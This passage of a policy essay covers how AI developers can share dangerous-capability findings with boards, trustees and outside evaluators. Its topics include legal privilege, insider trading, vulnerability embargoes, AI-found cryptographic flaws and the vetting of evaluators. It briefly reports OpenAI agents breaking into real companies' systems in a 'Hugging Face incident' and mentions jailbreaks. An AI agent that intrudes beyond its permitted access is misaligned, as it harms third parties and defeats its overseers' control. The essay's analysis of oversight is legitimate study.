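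In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls and other protections for young users. Campbell (2026) reported in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* that the suits also cover the company's recent trouble with rogue agents. To prove that OpenAI knew of a risk, the states will want its internal test results and warnings.

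Such documents can also become public. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, September 2026) describes newly unsealed court evidence in which OpenAI and Microsoft employees had privately warned that their products could replace journalism.

A company can reduce this risk by writing less down. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. All 23 lawyers they asked said they did not always encourage a final report on a breach, and about half usually told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer's instructions for written reports included "no adjectives, no adverbs". Interviews can't establish how common a practice is across an industry, but the number of lawyers who described this one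 is good evidence that companies have an incentive to write less down.

Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that without a written report, a company struggles to remember what went wrong, and its technical staff find it harder to argue for money to fix it. Some lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good. If AI developers did the same, an overseer who asked for every written report would get a flattering selection, and would hear about the worst results only in conversation, if at all.

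A company can lose legal privilege when its lawyers try to remove damaging material from its research. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold documents about its research on teenagers' mental health. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that the judge found Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work to reduce the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that a client seeks in order to commit or hide a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

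It isn't clear how widely other courts will follow that ruling. In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to overturn the Washington order, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026). Stein refused to apply the exception in the OpenAI case, where the plaintiffs had not shown that the lawyers' advice furthered a crime. A developer's lawyers can still safely ask testers to correct a careless sentence, but asking them to drop a result is much riskier.

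Fear of discovery is a weak reason to keep an existing finding from an overseer. The test records are already in the company's files, and a plaintiff can demand them whether or not the overseer has read them. The company must also preserve them once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Sharing adds some risk, because a plaintiff can also subpoena the evaluator's notes, and a board that has read a warning can't later deny knowing about it. But keeping directors ignorant for that reason would prevent them from fulfilling their duty to monitor the company's central risks.

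The developer should worry more about the hazardous information in a transcript than about the embarrassment it could cause. Before handing over a transcript, the developer should ask for a protective order, which a federal court can issue to let only the lawyers and their experts read it. Sealed documents are sometimes unsealed later, as the OpenAI evidence was, so the developer should also ask to produce the score without the method wherever the case allows.

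### Findings at listed companies

Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Google's parent company all have publicly traded shares. At such a company, a test result can also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A routine score usually wouldn't qualify, but a failed biology test that will delay the company's main product for six months very likely would.

The US rule on selective disclosure, Regulation FD, bars a listed company from giving material information to favoured investors before everyone else. It covers disclosures to market professionals, such as brokers and fund managers, and to shareholders who are likely to trade on the information. An evaluator who owns no shares normally falls outside it. The rule also exempts disclosures to anyone who owes the company a duty of trust or expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, so a developer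 can show a material finding to a trustee or evaluator under contract without announcing it publicly.

Those readers must then be careful about trading. Directors may not trade the company's shares while they hold material non-public information, and the same generally applies to consultants who receive it in confidence for the company's purposes. They may not tip off a friend either. In a case against the investor Mark Cuban, a Texas judge ruled in 2009 that a promise of confidentiality did not by itself include a promise not to trade. An appeals court set the ruling aside the next year without settling the question, so a careful developer puts both promises in the contract.

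Trading in another company's shares can also lead to liability for insider trading. In 2024 a California jury found an employee of the drug company Medivation liable because he had bought options in a similar company after learning that Medivation was about to be acquired. An evaluator who reads that a model has found an unpatched flaw in a listed company's software should not trade that company's shares or the developer's. These limits inconvenience the overseer, but they give the developer no reason to withhold the finding.

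### Sharing a finding and keeping most of the protection

A developer can keep most of its legal protection by writing up technical findings separately from legal advice. The table shows the probable effect of giving four kinds of document to an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

| Document | Likely protection | Effect of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and transcripts from a routine test | No privilege; parts may be trade secrets | Any trade secret normally survives |
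| Elicitation method | Trade secret | The secret normally survives |
| Consultant's analysis for an expected lawsuit | Work product | Usually survives, unless the evaluator is an adversary or may publish it |
| Lawyer's memo on liability | Privilege | The company probably loses the privilege |

In the virology example, the testers would write a factual report that gives the score, the method and any doubts about the result, without speculating about who might sue. That report would go to the trustees and the evaluator. The lawyer's memo would be a separate document for management and the directors. If the trustees wanted to know whether the law required the company to tell a regulator, the company could tell them what it had decided to do without handing over the memo. The trustees could also take the facts to their own lawyer, whose advice would belong to the trust.

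The confidentiality agreement can cover most of the remaining risk. It should include the promise not to trade and a lasting duty of confidence, subject to whistleblowers' legal protections. It should also require the evaluator to tell the developer promptly about any subpoena it may legally disclose, so that the developer has time to ask the court for a protective order before the evaluator has to hand anything over.

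## Embargoes on unpatched vulnerabilities

A confidentiality agreement mainly protects the developer. When a dangerous-capability finding includes an unpatched flaw in someone else's software, the people most at risk are that program's users. Security researchers handle such cases through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which usually has five steps:

1. Report: the finder privately sends the program's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the maker doesn't answer, or several makers share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report on.
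2. Confirmation: the maker reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. Embargo: the two sides agree on a publication date and keep the flaw secret until then.
4. Fix: the maker writes and tests a repair.
5. Publication: the maker releases the repair with a warning, and the finder publishes the details then or some weeks later.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they release a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can install it. The limit drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. Deadlines exist because some makers would otherwise leave a flaw unrepaired for years.

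By custom, only people who can help write or test the fix, and sometimes those who run critical systems, may learn of a flaw early. Independent directors and trustees can't help with the fix, so the custom excludes them. *Policy Pulse* (2026) recounts that vulnerability reports are exempt from export controls because early controls alarmed the security industry.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2017 researchers discovered that most modern processors could leak passwords and other secrets from one program to another. The flaws, known as Spectre and Meltdown, arose because processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the first of them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days, because the fix involved chips, operating systems and cloud services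 from many firms.

The largest cloud companies had months to prepare, but many smaller ones learned of the flaws from the news and had to protect their customers within days. The CERT Coordination Center had no advance notice either. It first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon changed that to installing updates. Intel did not tell the US government before the news broke, although *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel told Congress that it had informed only companies that could help protect users.

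But enough people already knew the secret for it to leak. Linux programmers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a major change without a good explanation. In late December, an AMD engineer hinted at the cause in a message about that change. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on 2 January, and the companies released the details the next day, six days early.

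Secrecy also raised suspicions about trading. Intel's chief executive sold about $24 million of shares in November 2017, months after Horn's report. Intel said the sale had nothing to do with the flaws.

Who was on the list mattered more than how many people were on it. Adding a few people from the CERT Coordination Center would have increased the risk of a leak only slightly and would probably have prevented the bad advice.

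### Flaws in an AI system

A flaw in an AI system may be a way around its safeguards, often called a jailbreak, or a weakness in the developer's network that would let an intruder reach the model weights. In both cases, the developer has to fix the flaw. If the model runs only on the developer's own machines, the fix protects every customer at once, so the embargo can be short.

Jailbreaks are harder to fix than most software flaws because a reworded version may still work after the fix. The same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, so the developer may need to warn its competitors. If the weights are already public, the developer can't fix the copies people have downloaded.

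A 2026 dispute broke down over confirming a reported vulnerability. Before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy took concerns to the government, which raised them with Anthropic. According to Lawfare, Anthropic "blew them off". The company later said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A written report would have let Anthropic's engineers, or an outside evaluator, reproduce the jailbreak and see how much it revealed.

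Overseers have a strong claim to hear about flaws in the developer's own systems, since these show how well the developer protects its models. If a flaw could have let an intruder reach the weights, directors should know when the developer found it, how long it had existed, whether anyone had exploited it and when it was fixed. They don't need the steps an intruder would have followed.

### Flaws that a model finds in other people's software

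When a model finds a flaw in someone else's program, the model's developer is the finder and depends on the program's maker for a fix. Anthropic closely followed the usual disclosure steps in 2026, after its researchers found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, with help from Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the researchers told HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and announced the attack on a public mailing list when they released their results. A leak could have harmed few people because HAWK was still a proposal.

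The usual steps work much less well when a model finds many flaws at once. Suppose it finds 1,000 in a week, in programs whose volunteer maintainers can repair 200 a month. After 90 days they have repaired about 600, and publishing on schedule would reveal the other 400 to attackers. Waiting for the last repair would take five months, and someone with a similar model might find the flaws in the meantime. Maintainers also have to identify and reject false reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, ended the project's payments for reported flaws after a flood of poor reports written with AI.

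Developers have responded by restricting who can use the models. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic said at the time that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found remained unpatched. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February, gives security professionals more capable tools after verifying their identities.

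A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but organisations outside the programme have to wait, as the smaller cloud companies did in 2018. Ireland's *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* called Anthropic's approach responsible and encouraged developers to give access to additional trusted companies and governments around the world, and to work with national incident-response teams.

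### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

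Many people confused these discoveries with research Anthropic had published two days earlier. That research described a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. Before publishing it, Anthropic showed it to the government and to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members come from universities, research institutions and industry. The group noted that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website does not explain how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority.

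Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods. They leave the US post-quantum standards untouched and have nothing to do with the lattice research. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

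The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody had said publicly whether the findings only weaken the algorithms' mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

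News of the findings reached people in stages:

| Who | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and CAISI | From summer 2026 | The companies' unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By early December | Enough to call the discovery new and valid |
| Cloudflare, an internet security company | By 2 December | Something its chief executive called "a big deal" |
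| Network owners and the public | 2 December | That weaknesses exist, and which methods sensitive networks should replace |
| The two companies' boards and Anthropic's trustees | Not public | Not public |

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the NSA briefed the British agency. Eight technology companies endorsed the US warning, but it isn't clear how many of them knew the details. The joint statement does not mention OpenAI's board or Anthropic's board and trustees, and neither company appears to have said elsewhere whether it told them. They may still have been told, since a careful company would not publish a list of everyone who knows.

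An ordinary embargo would have been a poor fit because no patch can fix a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Organisations have to replace the algorithms, which takes years. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Keeping the weaknesses secret until everyone had switched would have hidden the reason to hurry. The NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, and new algorithms can't protect data they already hold.

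So officials gave a warning without technical detail. It got companies' attention but also led to guesswork. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that people should assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption, could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) claimed far more than the NSA had. Bitcoin fell by nearly 12 percent the next day, and Cloudflare's shares rose by 15 percent, according to *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”* (Landymore, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an effort to avoid a repeat of that week's confusion.

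The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that panic will push organisations into hurried upgrades that take down important systems. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its short statement. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred a likely target from the methods the NSA told network owners to remove, and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had named the same target.

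There is a strong case for withholding the methods, because a capable government could use them while most of the internet still depends on the old algorithms. There is less reason to withhold the algorithms' names. If Valsorda's guess is right, a skilled attacker could have made it too, while many of the people who run ordinary systems still didn't know what to replace first.

### Duties to report a flaw

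The law seldom requires someone who finds a flaw in another company's product to report it. Most reporting duties fall on the maker, and they often begin only after someone has exploited the flaw.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. It must also inform affected users. The reports go to a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national team may delay passing a report to other countries if spreading it would be dangerous.

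A flaw that a model finds in a closed test does not trigger these deadlines, because nobody has exploited it. The Act defines active exploitation as use by a malicious actor without the system owner's permission, and it isn't clear whether this covers a developer's runaway AI agent that uses a flaw to break into a real company's systems. OpenAI's agents broke into such systems in the Hugging Face incident and may have used a flaw to do so.

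The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches of their own systems, including theft of the model weights. The deadline does not cover a flaw that nobody has exploited, because it is not yet a breach.

China's rules apply earlier. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer therefore probably couldn't show such a flaw to a foreign evaluator. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud. The company's staff had reported a serious flaw in the program Log4j to the American foundation that maintains it, but hadn't promptly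 told the ministry.

None of these rules requires anyone to tell a director or trustee.

### Whether an overseer belongs on the list

The case for withholding a finding from overseers is stronger for a vulnerability under embargo than for most other dangerous-capability findings. Overseers can't repair the flaw, and the maker shared its plans for a fix on the understanding that few people would know.

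But directors may have to decide when to release the model that found the flaw. If the company releases it before the fix is ready, any customer who gets past its safeguards might use it to find the flaw again. An embargo on the details then gives much less protection, even if everyone keeps the secret. A director who doesn't know about the embargo can't take this risk into account.

Notice without technical detail would usually be enough. It could state:

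- when the model found the flaw and when the company reported it;
- who knows the details, by organisation and number of people;
- how serious the flaw is, and whether the maker agrees;
- when the embargo ends and whether a fix is likely by then;
- whether the model awaiting release could find the flaw again.

In 2025 Project Zero began, on a trial basis, to announce publicly which product a flaw affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire, within about a week of reporting the flaw. An attacker learns very little from the name of a web browser with millions of lines of code, but much more from the name of a cryptographic algorithm, because only a few are in wide use and anyone can study their mathematics. A developer could tell its directors that a flaw affects "widely used encryption" without naming the algorithm.

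In the December case, such notice would have let directors check the companies' claim to have reported the weaknesses "promptly", which outsiders can't do without the dates of discovery. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked companies to pause work on this kind of mathematics, but that it is unclear whether every company complied. Directors could also have asked how their own company responded.

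Directors can't judge from a notice whether the weakness is as mild as management says, so the board might still need a delegate, in this case a cryptographer. Soghoian gives another reason to involve someone independent. People outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether the government keeps a flaw secret, he argues, because the NSA also breaks codes and may want to exploit the flaw. A company's delegate could not overrule the NSA, but could tell the board if the agency's reasons for delay seemed weak.

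Trustees and safety committees need the same short notice if they can influence a release, but unpaid advisers usually don't need it. The promise not to trade matters even when the notice is this vague, as the price movements in early December show.

A developer can also let overseers check its account later without giving them the details now. It writes a full report of the flaw and gives the overseers a hash, a short code computed from the report's text. They can't work out the report from the hash, but when the developer releases the report at the end of the embargo, they can use the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic published hashes for some of the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

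## Vetting overseers for security and conflicts of interest

A developer has to trust the people it tells about an embargoed flaw, even if it sends them only a short notice, so it will want to check them first. Security vetting is meant to find people who might leak a finding or be pressured into leaking it, while independence screening is meant to find people who would gain from a favourable verdict on the developer.

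People often pass the security check but fail the conflict-of-interest check, or the reverse. A former employee who still owns shares in the company has kept its secrets for years and would lose money from a leak, but would also lose money if the board delayed a model. A professor who has long criticised the company gains nothing from a favourable verdict, but may keep files on an unprotected laptop. A developer that uses one procedure for both checks will probably choose too many insiders, because people it already knows seem safer.

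### What government investigators weigh

Only classified findings require a government clearance, but a company designing its own vetting can learn from how officials decide who gets one. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set out 13 subjects for US agencies to consider. Officials look at the whole person, including how recent and serious any misconduct was and whether someone could use it to pressure them. Lying to investigators is a serious concern in itself, and officials resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

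A private company can copy only some of this. The table groups the 13 guidelines and gives the usual position for a US employer.

| Guidelines | What worries investigators | Can a company copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States; foreign influence; foreign preference | Divided loyalty, or contacts who could apply pressure | Partly: it can ask everyone about foreign employers, funders and government contacts |
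| Financial considerations | Heavy debts or unexplained wealth | Partly: a credit check needs consent, and some states restrict it |
| Criminal conduct | A record of breaking the law | Partly: in California, normally only after a conditional job offer |
| Alcohol consumption; drug involvement; psychological conditions | Impaired judgment or reliability | Mostly not: disability law limits medical questions |
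| Sexual behaviour | Conduct that is criminal or invites blackmail | Rarely, and sexual orientation is off limits |
| Personal conduct; handling protected information; use of information technology | Dishonesty, earlier leaks, misuse of computers | Yes, through references and past employers |
| Outside activities | Other work that conflicts with keeping secrets | Yes |

The last two rows are probably the most useful to a developer. In deciding whether to share a virology transcript with someone, whether they have mishandled confidential files before matters more than whether they drink.

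Federal law bars most employers from discriminating by national origin. It also limits discrimination by citizenship status, except where a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A developer may need to know an overseer's citizenship to comply with the deemed-export rule, but it should ask everyone the same question and use the answer only for licensing. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that, as part of its export checks, it had required green-card holders to show foreign passports as a condition of employment.

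These employment laws may not protect an independent director or a trustee, who usually isn't an employee. But they bind an evaluation firm when it chooses its staff, and a separate law against racial discrimination in contracts also covers ancestry. Birthplace is also poor evidence of risk. Under the government's guidelines, officials consider what a foreign relationship could lead a person to do, and deep ties to the United States can outweigh that concern.

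### Why most of the people a screen flags are harmless

Suppose that one in every 1,000 candidates would leak a finding. A screen catches 80 percent of these people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 candidates there are 100 real risks, of whom the screen catches 80. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless candidates. The share of flagged people who are real risks is therefore

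80 ÷ (80 + 4,995) = 1.6 percent.

The screen still reduces the risk, since about one in 4,700 of those who pass is a risk, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. But a developer that rejects everyone it flags will lose more than 60 harmless candidates for each risky one, and few people understand both virology and AI testing. Even with only 20 candidates, there is a 98 percent chance that none is a risk, but a 64 percent chance that the screen flags at least one harmless person.

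If the developer runs a second check on only the people it has flagged, using an independent method of the same accuracy, 64 real risks and about 250 harmless people remain flagged, so the share of real risks among them rises to 20 percent. However, the two checks together miss 36 of the 100 risks, while the first alone misses 20. The share also depends on the starting rate, which may be higher for overseers if foreign intelligence services target them. If one candidate in 100 were a risk, 14 percent of the people flagged by the first screen would be real risks.

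The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to lie detectors, which US agencies use for screening but federal law bars most private employers from using. Its example has 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence gave reason to expect. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Reducing that number to 39 would mean missing eight of the spies.

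The Council advised agencies that use the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. A developer could make the same mistake with a background check, for instance by letting a vetted evaluator take transcripts home.

### Leaks by people who had passed

Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents in 2013. He worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and said he acted because he thought the agency's surveillance was wrong. Vetters who ask about debts or foreign contacts are unlikely to identify someone like him, because his motive was conscience and may have formed only after he saw the material. An overseer who reads an alarming test result could also feel bound by conscience to disclose it, and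 a developer can reduce that risk by giving overseers a legitimate way to raise concerns.

Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also had a Top Secret clearance. He shared classified documents with an online chat group, apparently to impress its members. His superiors had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and raised concerns with him twice more in the following months, but he kept his access until his arrest in April 2023. The warning signs at work were better evidence of the risk he posed than anything in his background file.

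Developers face the same problem with their own staff. On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, an employee the company trusted got around its computer security with a simple recorder.

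Vetting people also does not fix weak computer systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. Other intrusion attempts followed in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A developer that investigates six evaluators in depth should put at least as much effort into securing the machines that hold their notes.

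### Who counts as independent

Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators in October 2026. Evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong, and independence from the company they evaluate. They shouldn't hold equity in that company or depend on it financially or operationally.

The ban on equity is easy to apply, but financial dependence is a matter of degree. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's share, $200 million a year would be well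 under 1 percent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue, though the specialist unit that does the work might depend on the contract much more. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want models to look safe, whoever pays for the test.

A nonprofit can have similar difficulties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The organisation holds no equity in AI developers and had done no paid evaluations when it updated the policy in November 2026. It bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it, or if they or their spouse have a significant financial interest in it. These are good rules for individuals, but the organisation may still hesitate to offend the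 people who supply more than a third of its income.

Transluce designed its policy to fit AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps:

- Its checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but misses recent jobs and pending offers. One person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the form still recorded no simultaneous employment.
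- It requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls the firm.

The first gap is more serious, because someone who hopes to be hired has a reason to judge the developer leniently. In the METR example, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so readers could at least take the job talks into account. Other fields have stricter rules that the forum could borrow. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion of a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. A developer could likewise let a virologist with a conflict of interest explain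 a transcript to the evaluators but leave the verdict to people without one.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would prevent evaluators from working at another lab while embedded at one.

This rule mainly concerns leaks, and it could make evaluators less independent, because a firm that may serve only one developer has no other client to turn to if that developer ends the contract. METR has since made agreements with both companies, which would be impossible if the bar applied to whole organisations. The bar is a reasonable precaution when applied to individuals, though it means that nobody sees both companies' secrets closely enough to compare them. It does not stop an evaluator from leaving one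 lab and starting at the other within days, so it would need a waiting period to do much good.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from the effective altruism movement and share staff and board members with one another and with the AI industry. Effective altruism tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of its largest donors consider AI a threat to human survival.

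Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

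METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and argues that METR would probably have to step aside if the rules for financial auditors applied. Those rules are strict about auditors' close family and future jobs. Under US law, for example, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

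The critics conflate two complaints. Donors who fear AI might push an evaluator towards alarming conclusions, while friends and future employers at a lab might push it towards reassuring ones. Only the second gives reason to expect a verdict that favours the developer. A belief that AI is dangerous is not a financial interest, and a rule against it would exclude many of the people who have studied the danger most. Still, a board should know when all its evaluators share the same assumptions, and could add someone from outside the movement.

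AI companies and safety officials respond that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to judging models. This is a good reason to hire them, but a weak reason to let them sign off on the final assessment of a recent employer. METR's review of Anthropic's employee survey exposed serious weaknesses in the company's evidence, which shows that an evaluator with these ties can be critical. But the review agreed with the company's conclusion, so it doesn't show whether METR would oppose a release.

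### When the company chooses who is trustworthy

Vetting lets a company choose its own overseers. It can reject a critic on security grounds and decline to explain why, because the explanation would be confidential. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

The effect can be large even if everyone appointed is qualified. Suppose that five of ten qualified candidates are known to be strict about weak evidence, and a board picks a panel of three at random. The panel has about an 8 percent chance of including none of the five. If the company first rejects three of those five as security risks, the chance rises to 29 percent.

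The company can fairly reply that it has to live with the consequences of a leak and knows best who is trying to steal from it. This justifies a right to object to a candidate, provided the company gives someone its reason.

An independent vetting firm could hear the reason in confidence. It could also keep a candidate's debts or criminal record from the company and report only whether the person passed. One check could serve several developers. But the firm needs the right incentives. The Justice Department accused USIS, the contractor that did Snowden's 2011 background check, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations without a full review to collect its fees sooner. Its parent company settled in 2015 by giving up its claim to at least $30 million that it said the government owed it.

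Government investigators can see criminal and intelligence records that a private firm can't, and they don't profit from a model's release. But they are slow, rarely clear foreigners, and can come under political pressure, as the order against Christopher Krebs showed. For unclassified findings, they would do better to provide specific warnings, such as a candidate's known contact with a foreign intelligence service, than to decide whom to approve. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

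Until a public system exists, the fairest arrangement is probably to divide the work. The board's independent directors or the trustees would choose the candidates and judge their conflicts of interest. An outside firm would vet the candidates for security against published criteria, and the company could object only by giving that firm a written reason. The candidate should be able to answer any objection that doesn't reveal a secret.

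All vetting of directors has to happen before they take their seats, because executives can't exclude a sitting director by declaring that the director has failed it.

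## Reading rooms, embedded teams and need-to-know rules

An overseer who passes every background check can still lose a laptop, so developers also need to control how overseers read dangerous material. The options range from a locked room with one document in it to a desk in the developer's office. More open arrangements let overseers verify more, but the developer must rely more on their care and honesty.

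### A supervised room

The developer puts the material on a computer with no network connection. Readers leave their phones and laptops outside, and an employee makes sure nobody copies anything. A reading room suits a director who needs to read a virology transcript once before a vote.

The director can check whether the transcript supports the score and whether the model refused some of the tasks, but can't rerun the test or tell whether the company held back other transcripts.

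A reading room prevents wholesale copying and leaves nothing on the reader's own devices for an intruder to steal, but it can't stop the reader from remembering what they read. Few people could memorise the roughly 13,500 letters of a flu virus's genome, but a virologist could easily remember the one change that made it spread. Notes taken out of the room may also contain the dangerous part, and if the company checks them first, it learns what the overseer suspects. The overseer could instead lock the notes in the room and come back to read them there.

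Opponents in US patent lawsuits use rooms like this to read each other's source code. The federal court for Northern California, which hears many disputes between technology companies, publishes a model order for such cases. Under the order, the owner of the code provides a secured computer without internet access, often at its lawyers' office, and may watch the readers, but only to prevent copying. Readers can get paper copies of the limited portions they need for court documents. The order can also bar people who have read the other side's most sensitive technical material from helping to write patents in that field until two years after the case ends.

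These readers get access even though they work for the code owner's opponent in court, so distrust of an overseer justifies using a supervised room better than it justifies refusing access altogether. The comparison is imperfect because a judge can settle a dispute over printouts, whereas an unpaid adviser usually has nobody to appeal to.

### A company laptop

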